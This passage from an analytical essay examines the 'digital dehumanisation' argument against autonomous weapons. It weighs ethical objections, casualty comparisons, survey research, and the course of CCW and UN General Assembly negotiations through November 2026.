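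One objection is that a dead soldier is dead no matter who or what killed him. Rosert and Sauer reply that the machine has made him a mere "data point" and denied him recognition as a human being. They think using machines to kill matters even more for the society that does it. They fear that society may lose touch with humanitarian norms if none of its soldiers has to bear the burden of killing.

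### Eight deaths or five

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could behave better than soldiers, because anger and frustration would not cloud their judgement. He has a point about human error. Renic and Schwarz, who disagree with him, cite a 2018 study that found human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties from American action in Afghanistan.

Suppose an army has to drive a group of fighters out of a village of 400 civilians. It can expect to kill eight civilians if it sends a human unit, and five if it sends autonomous weapons. The military result and the army's own losses would be the same. Anyone who thinks that dignity rules out autonomous weapons has to say that the commander should send the human unit, even though it can be expected to kill three more civilians.

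Nobody knows in advance which villagers would die, but each runs a 2% risk with the human unit and a 1.25% risk with the machines, so each has a reason to prefer the machines. The machines are meant to select enemy fighters, whom the law allows the army to kill. If the army sends the human unit, three more villagers would die, largely to spare those fighters an undignified death.

Skerker and colleagues accept that a principled objection must hold even if the machines would minimise casualties, but they decline to say whether their own objection outweighs the lives saved. Two of them, Jenkins and Purves, had earlier defended the weapons. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), they argued that where an army may send soldiers, it can send machines instead and still show respect if it expects them to kill fewer civilians. They were answering Sparrow's article of the same name, which concluded that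 the case for calling the weapons evil in themselves was weaker than critics had sometimes maintained, but strong enough to support a prohibition. Sparrow replied that it is a mistake to judge respect only by the civilians spared, because the weapon still fails to acknowledge the humanity of the people it targets.

A defender of the dignity argument could set a threshold by saying that dignity is worth three lives but not three hundred. Many people think about torture this way. But better machines might eventually save enough lives to cross the threshold, and then the argument would depend on the technology after all.

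One can also reject the choice. Sharkey notes that the sensors and software that might save civilians could just as well inform a human commander. If soldiers with the same equipment would kill five civilians, or six, there is much less reason to leave the decision to the machine. This is probably the best practical reply, although it fails where the machine's advantage is its speed or where the enemy has jammed the radio link.

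### Systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz doubt that the numbers would turn out as Arkin hopes. Soldiers do commit atrocities in a rage, but much of the worst killing in history has been cold and orderly. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons would encourage this second kind. Their examples range from colonial wars to the Nazi camps, though they say plainly that using the weapons is not morally close to genocide. Vietnam is perhaps the most useful comparison. Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead, and American soldiers came to see anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a potential enemy.

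In their account, such systems harm both their targets and their users. The system reduces a target to what its classification records about him, leaving out individual facts that might have saved him. Their argument about users draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's work on mass violence. People defer to authority, and operators tend to treat a computer they barely understand as an authority. Routine gives operators procedures to follow and few occasions to question them. Eventually they stop acting on their own judgement, which Kelman saw as a dehumanisation of the perpetrator. An intelligence source described something similar in the American drone programme, where analysts called a man under surveillance a "selector" and no longer used his name.

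They also answer the point that an autonomous drone and a piloted one may carry the same missile. Like Brehm, they object to the process that selects the victim, regardless of what the missile does to him.

The history supports them only in part. It suggests that reducing people to categories weakens restraint. But people made the decisions in all of these cases, so keeping humans in the process may protect potential victims less than the campaign hopes. The evidence from drones is mixed too. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that the dehumanisation occurred mainly at the policy level, and that many accounts stress the intimacy and strain of the work. Horowitz cites research showing that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress at rates similar to those of pilots in crewed aircraft.

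In the village example, they would worry that the army might launch more such operations if machines made them easy. Eight machine operations would kill as many civilians as five human ones. Barack Obama said in 2020 that the machinery of the drone programme "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. This is a serious argument, but it is about how many people die, so good evidence could refute it.

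### What opinion surveys can show

Paul Lushenko, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army when he published *Drone Strike* (2023), is one of the few researchers to take up the campaign's language. His *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2025) quotes the campaign's warning that such weapons reduce people "to data points". He observes that nobody has tested whether new weapons gain public support because they dehumanise their targets. He distinguishes animalistic dehumanisation, which likens people to animals and works through contempt, from the mechanistic or "digital" kind, which likens them to objects and works through indifference.

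In a preregistered experiment, his team asks a representative sample of Americans about US drone strikes. The team varies whether the target is described in words or shown in pictures, and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. It is also running the experiment with a representative sample of Israelis, to see whether the war in Gaza affects the answers. The article, from November 2025, gives no sample sizes or results, only a prediction that pictures of people as objects will probably affect support more than words that liken them to animals. If the experiment always pairs pictures with objects and words with animals, it will be hard to tell whether any difference comes from the kind of dehumanisation or from the pictures.

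Lushenko reports two earlier studies of drone strikes. His team varied the target's skin colour and location in one, and sex, gender role and race in the other. None of these changes raised Americans' support for the strikes. Support was highest in the control groups, where these details did not vary, and Lushenko suggests that how much people know about a target can affect their attitude to a strike. This fits the campaign's worry, but the strikes were not autonomous.

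Surveys about autonomous weapons suggest that people care a lot about mistakes. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large American sample, examined concerns about accidents, responsibility and the indignity of automated killing. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought the weapons more error-prone than human-operated ones. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about targeting risks. Rosert and Sauer rely on simpler polls, in which 55% of Americans opposed the weapons in 2013 and, in 2018, 71% of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war. They call the public's reaction mostly visceral, but the experiments suggest that it is also partly a judgement about accuracy, which more accurate machines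 could change.

None of this can settle whether the dignity argument is right. If Lushenko finds that pictures of people as objects raise support for strikes, that will be evidence that such images weaken restraint, much as Renic and Schwarz fear, but not that the strikes wrong their targets. If he finds no effect, the strikes may still wrong their targets, since a majority can be indifferent to an injustice. But surveys can show how many people share the campaign's intuition and how firmly they hold it. A good test would be to ask people whether they would still object to a machine that kills five civilians where soldiers would kill eight.

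## What the argument has achieved in the treaty talks

Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can meaningfully control and those that target people, and to regulate the rest. *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Article 36's pamphlet for the campaign, explains how this would work. The model starts with every system that applies force based on sensor readings. It first prohibits those whose target profiles represent people, whether or not the weapon is meant to kill, and then those that users cannot control, such as systems that set their own goals. Users of the remaining systems would have to limit where those systems operate, for how long and against what.

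Under this model, the Super aEgis II sentry gun would be illegal in its automatic mode. The Brimstone anti-tank missile and the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles, would be legal under certain conditions. The pamphlet also lists "black box" systems as uncontrollable, including some whose target profiles come from machine learning. That category would be much larger now than when Article 36 wrote the pamphlet.

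The digital dehumanisation argument supports the second demand most directly. The other two are about control, and someone who cares only about civilian casualties, or about commanders obeying the law, could accept both. But those two demands would not stop an army from using a predictable, well-tested weapon against enemy infantry in a small area for ten minutes. To rule that out, the campaign needs a reason that still applies when the weapon works as intended, and the pamphlet's reason is dignity. It adds that a ban would keep software from reproducing discrimination.

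### The ICRC's case for the same ban

The ICRC also wants an anti-personnel prohibition, but argues for it differently. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed adding a paragraph 35 bis to the draft that diplomats were discussing. The paragraph would ban the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The three triggers come from the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines.

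The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of IHL violations. The risk is to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It adds that police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. States and armed groups might also modify or misuse them, and criminals or terrorists might obtain them.

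The paper mentions ethical concerns in general terms but does not argue from dignity. The ICRC had given ethics more weight in 2021, when it first recommended the ban and cited ethical considerations alongside the law. Its later case is easier for diplomats to accept because they need not take a view on what dignity requires. But that case is also easier to test and therefore to undermine. A machine that reliably recognised surrender would remove much of the first worry. The argument about misuse is harder to undermine this way, because a more accurate anti-personnel weapon might appeal more to a repressive police force. However, that argument also applies to many other weapons that states are willing to keep.

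### What the drafts contained

The ICRC and the campaign were trying to change a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties whose meetings in Geneva decide by consensus. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether there would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a working draft, known as the rolling text, in 2024 and revised it until 2026.

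The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has no anti-personnel prohibition and does not mention dignity. Most of its prohibitions restate IHL, such as those on using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects states cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. But the text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which partly meets the campaign's demands on control. Human Rights Watch objected that the text did not explicitly prohibit weapons that inherently lack such control. The organisation also asked for a ban on systems that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity.

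A few provisions come closer to the campaign's argument. One includes "due regard for ethical considerations" as part of operating the weapons under a responsible chain of command. Another repeats an old formula that protects civilians and combatants under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. States should also take measures against unintended bias, including bias in data sets, and against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily. Neither kind of measure would help an enemy soldier whom the machine had identified correctly, because the first addresses misclassification and the second addresses people who no longer really decide.

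The closest the draft came to prohibiting anti-personnel use was a line saying that states should restrict these weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this excluded people, but its stated purpose was to protect civilians and civilian property, so it was probably not meant to ban attacks on soldiers. The ICRC understood it as limiting attacks to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon. By August 2026 the draft no longer contained this restriction, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

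### What states cut, and why

When the GGE met in March 2026, the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations thought this too weak. Some governments also objected to terms that existing IHL does not contain. Pakistan replied that the safeguards should be judged by whether they could deal with the problems of this century. Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions.

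Several more deletions followed in the last week of talks, which began on 31 August. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the deletion. Norway told the meeting that afternoon that the draft was a "razor-thin landing zone" and "hardly reflects the ambitions" Norway had brought to the work.

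The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, in the early hours of 5 September. The official date is 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock". Human Rights Watch found that the final text no longer referred to ethical considerations or to design and development, and no longer required weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covered only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts had covered international law as a whole. The measures against bias probably survived, since Peru and Armenia had praised them on 3 September and Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions.

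The ethical reference was a small loss in itself, because "due regard" committed states to very little. A commander could have shown it and still used an autonomous weapon against infantry. Dropping design and development may matter more to the campaign, because Human Rights Watch argues that developers turn people into data long before an attack. The narrower scope also makes it harder for the campaign to connect war with policing and borders. Panama had told the United Nations meeting that IHL is not the only law that applies in armed conflict. The chair later described the final text as covering international law "applicable in armed conflict", which sounds slightly wider than Human Rights Watch's account but still leaves out ordinary policing.

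The report's description of an autonomous weapon may also complicate a future ban on targeting people. Paragraph 25 covers weapons and other technology that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), which quotes and analyses the paragraph, suggests that this could include a loose network of sensors and analytical software, even if some parts might only feed information to an autonomous weapon.

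The description may also be too narrow. The chair told the United Nations meeting on 4 September that "specific group of targets" means targets chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular enemy formation. His explanation implies that the description could exclude a weapon sent against such a group but would cover one that picks its own targets from a general category. If so, a rule that used this description might not protect the members of a platoon that a commander had picked out, even if sensors then selected each of them. The commander would have thought about the platoon, but the campaign would want someone to think about each soldier.

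Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the same two countries and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Neither Human Rights Watch nor van Rooijen says which government wanted the ethical reference removed. Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but didn't name them.

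The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the record of a preparatory meeting held the following week, sets out Russia's general position. Russia holds that IHL already applies fully and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It thinks the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. The United States has held for years that existing law is enough. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes Pentagon policy as a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". It adds that the machine need not be able to judge whether a target is lawful, because there are other ways to ensure that an attack is lawful. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text created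 no new obligations, and said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

This view is a problem for the dignity argument, which objects even to killings that IHL allows. The campaign therefore has to persuade states to add to the law, in a body where any one of them can block agreement. States disagree about what human control means, but the idea has won more support, presumably because even Russia agrees that it helps armies obey the law.

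### The Review Conference of November 2026

Stop Killer Robots supported the text even though it omitted a ban on anti-personnel weapons. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published before the last session, the campaign complained that states "have not addressed" these weapons and listed a ban among the issues not under discussion at the GGE. It still urged governments to start negotiating from the text and deal with those weapons later. This was reasonable if negotiations were close, since the campaign could hardly win the ban in a group that was not discussing it, but governments might treat the text as a finished compromise.

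The parties took up the GGE's report at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The United States wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). On 21 November the conference gave experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument from the September elements, and left open whether it would be binding. The experts will meet in March 2027 and again in August and September.

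*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, welcomed a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots, which had wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year, called the result a "watered-down mandate". The new mandate still goes further than the old one, which called only for elements. But the experts will start from a text with no anti-personnel prohibition, and under the usual consensus rule, a single government can keep one out.

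There is a way around that rule. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol, and a negotiating conference follows if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. Seventy parties had backed negotiations on the rolling text by September, more than the required 65, but they backed versions written before the last round of cuts. Many of them also wanted to negotiate within the CCW by consensus, and some might not want a conference that Russia and the United States opposed.

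### The General Assembly, and what the counts measure

States can also make progress through the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of a major military power. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions received 164 votes in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. The United States voted for the first two and against the third, so a vote in favour does not amount to support for a treaty.

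The first resolution refers to concerns from "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives", but does not mention dignity or dehumanisation. Secretary-General António Guterres collected states' views, as the resolution requested, and published his report in 2024. In it he repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and regulate other autonomous weapons. His proposal is close to the campaign's first and third demands, but it does not single out weapons that target people. Several of the replies published with the report raise human dignity.

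Guterres has sometimes gone further when speaking for himself. In October 2023, he and the ICRC's president jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral line that we must not cross". Their statement, which needed no government's agreement, is about as close as a senior UN official has come to the campaign's argument. The phrase "digital dehumanisation" appears mostly in the campaign's own writing, including Varella's report on the March talks and the campaign's 2025 submission to Guterres.

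Campaigners often quote the number of states on their side, but the figures measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) distinguishes two of them, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives another.

| What the states supported | Number | When |
|---|---|---|
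| A binding instrument, in any statement on record | 130 | By September 2026 |
| Negotiations based on the GGE's text | 76, including 70 CCW parties | By September 2026 |
| A binding instrument, as counted halfway through the Review Conference | 98 | November 2026 |
| The General Assembly resolution, in the First Committee | 163 | October 2026 |

The second figure rose quickly. In September 2025, 42 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan, supported Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). A statement from the African group helped raise the total to 76 a year later. Automated Decision Research notes that some of these states have never explicitly called for a binding instrument, so not all of them are among the 130. It also found that the states most active in the talks were more divided than the totals suggest. Of the 26 that spoke most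 often in March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

None of these figures shows how many states would vote to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A government could be among the 130 because it wants rules on human control, and still expect to use autonomous weapons against enemy soldiers.
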